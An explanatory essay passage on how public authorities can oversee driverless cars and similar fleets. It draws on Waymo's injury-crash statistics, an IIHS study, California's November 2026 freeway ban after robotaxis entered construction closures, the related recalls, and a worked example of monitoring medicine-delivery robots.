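A public authority can learn a lot from outcomes. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Its data page gives 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas:

1 − 0.67 ÷ 3.77 = 82 per cent fewer

Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent rarer.

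People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" on its blog, but acknowledges on its data page that no perfect comparison between people and driverless cars exists.

Researchers at the IIHS reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. The IIHS puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent. Waymo's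 rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

A passenger could hear a true explanation of every manoeuvre a Waymo car makes and still not know whether the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Injury figures measure this directly, without anyone needing to know why a car braked or turned, and false explanations from the controller can't distort them.

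### Why California still barred the cars from freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman says Waymo's cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo told Fortune that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

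Waymo had known about the fault for months. Its safety committee began reviewing six such events on 20 April, Neowin reports. After more incidents on 18 May, the company stopped its freeway rides, and on 12 June it notified the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a recall. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement, the recall covers up to 3,871 driving systems. Quartz (2026) attributes the fault to software that either failed to detect closure signs or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July, and by November the cars were driving into closures again.

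Later that month, Waymo announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals.

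The crash figures are compatible with the ban because they leave out much of what worried the DMV. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since it has too few freeway miles for a useful result, and Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. This matches how police record crashes, but it means that when a car speeds past a road worker and misses by a metre, the near miss isn't counted and the miles are recorded as crash-free.

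Even a figure that included freeways might hide the problem. If Waymo's cars had injured people in 20 construction zones, the total would have risen from 182 crashes to 202, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 82 to 80 per cent. Road workers would have faced nearly all of the extra danger, while passengers elsewhere got most of the benefit.

The lack of injuries also does not show that the closures were safe to drive through. If each of the three cars near Burlingame had a 50 per cent chance of hitting someone, all three would still have got through without hitting anyone one time in eight. The three cars also made the same mistake at the same place, as one would expect of cars that share software.

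Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another difficulty with Sataua. Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its current cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo combines data from different software versions because smaller samples give less certain results. That is reasonable for judging the service so far, but an authority approving a new update needs tests of that update. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. It decides that in a separate review before each release. The company publishes no separate result for deaths because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for one.

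The ban is easier to justify because the fault had returned after an attempted repair and road workers had no say in the risk. It may still do harm. If the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, passengers who switch to human-driven taxis face more risk. Groveman's reasons don't include how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so nobody can calculate whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes. But the DMV used its power narrowly. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. The company still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and it can have the restriction lifted by showing that its corrections work.

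### What an authority should collect

Reports of dangerous behaviour give supervisors some of the information that crash counts miss. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found this through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) discloses that on faster roads the cars may slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. A regulator can act on either report before anyone gets hurt, if the company looks for such events and admits to them.

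If an authority is told that the software sometimes missed closure signs and sometimes misjudged other hazards, it can ask for tests of both faults. November's incidents are a good reason to demand the results before cars return to the freeway, even if the explanation of the repair is convincing.

To calculate crash rates, an authority also needs to know how much each fleet is used. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage, so the IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The reports also needed a lot of cleaning, since 1,692 records described 977 incidents. Teoh and colleagues read each account by hand, a method they call "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

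California's new rules also require companies to answer calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and allow officials to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. At 65 mph, a car travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. The order can keep later cars away from a fire, but an officer facing an approaching car needs it to obey a raised hand, which is why the recall over hand signals matters.

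An authority watching medicine robots could notice problems that no household would. If 10,000 robots like Ruth's each made two wrong deliveries in 1,000 evening trips, the fleet would average 20 mistakes an evening, and chance alone would seldom push the number above 30. An update that doubled the error rate would raise the count to about 40, which would stand out after a single evening. Ruth would get a wrong packet about every 250 evenings instead of every 500, and she could easily think it was bad luck.

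This assumes that somebody discovers every wrong packet. If the maker hears about only one in four, the count rises from five to ten, and the authority might need a week to be sure. Barcode rejections would give an earlier warning. The scanners in this fleet would stop about 2,140 trips on a normal evening. If the pharmacy's new boxes confused the robots, that number could rise sharply before many people received the wrong tablets. The maker should report those stops along with the software version and the lighting.

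The authority would then need a narrower power than a general shutdown. If it switched off 10,000 robots at a quarter to eight, thousands of people might miss their medicine. With a narrower power, it could order the maker to restore the previous version that evening, if that version had a better record, or to stop medicine deliveries only once pharmacists or nurses had taken them over. Ruth would need to know before eight o'clock whether the robot was coming, but she could be told why after she had her tablets.
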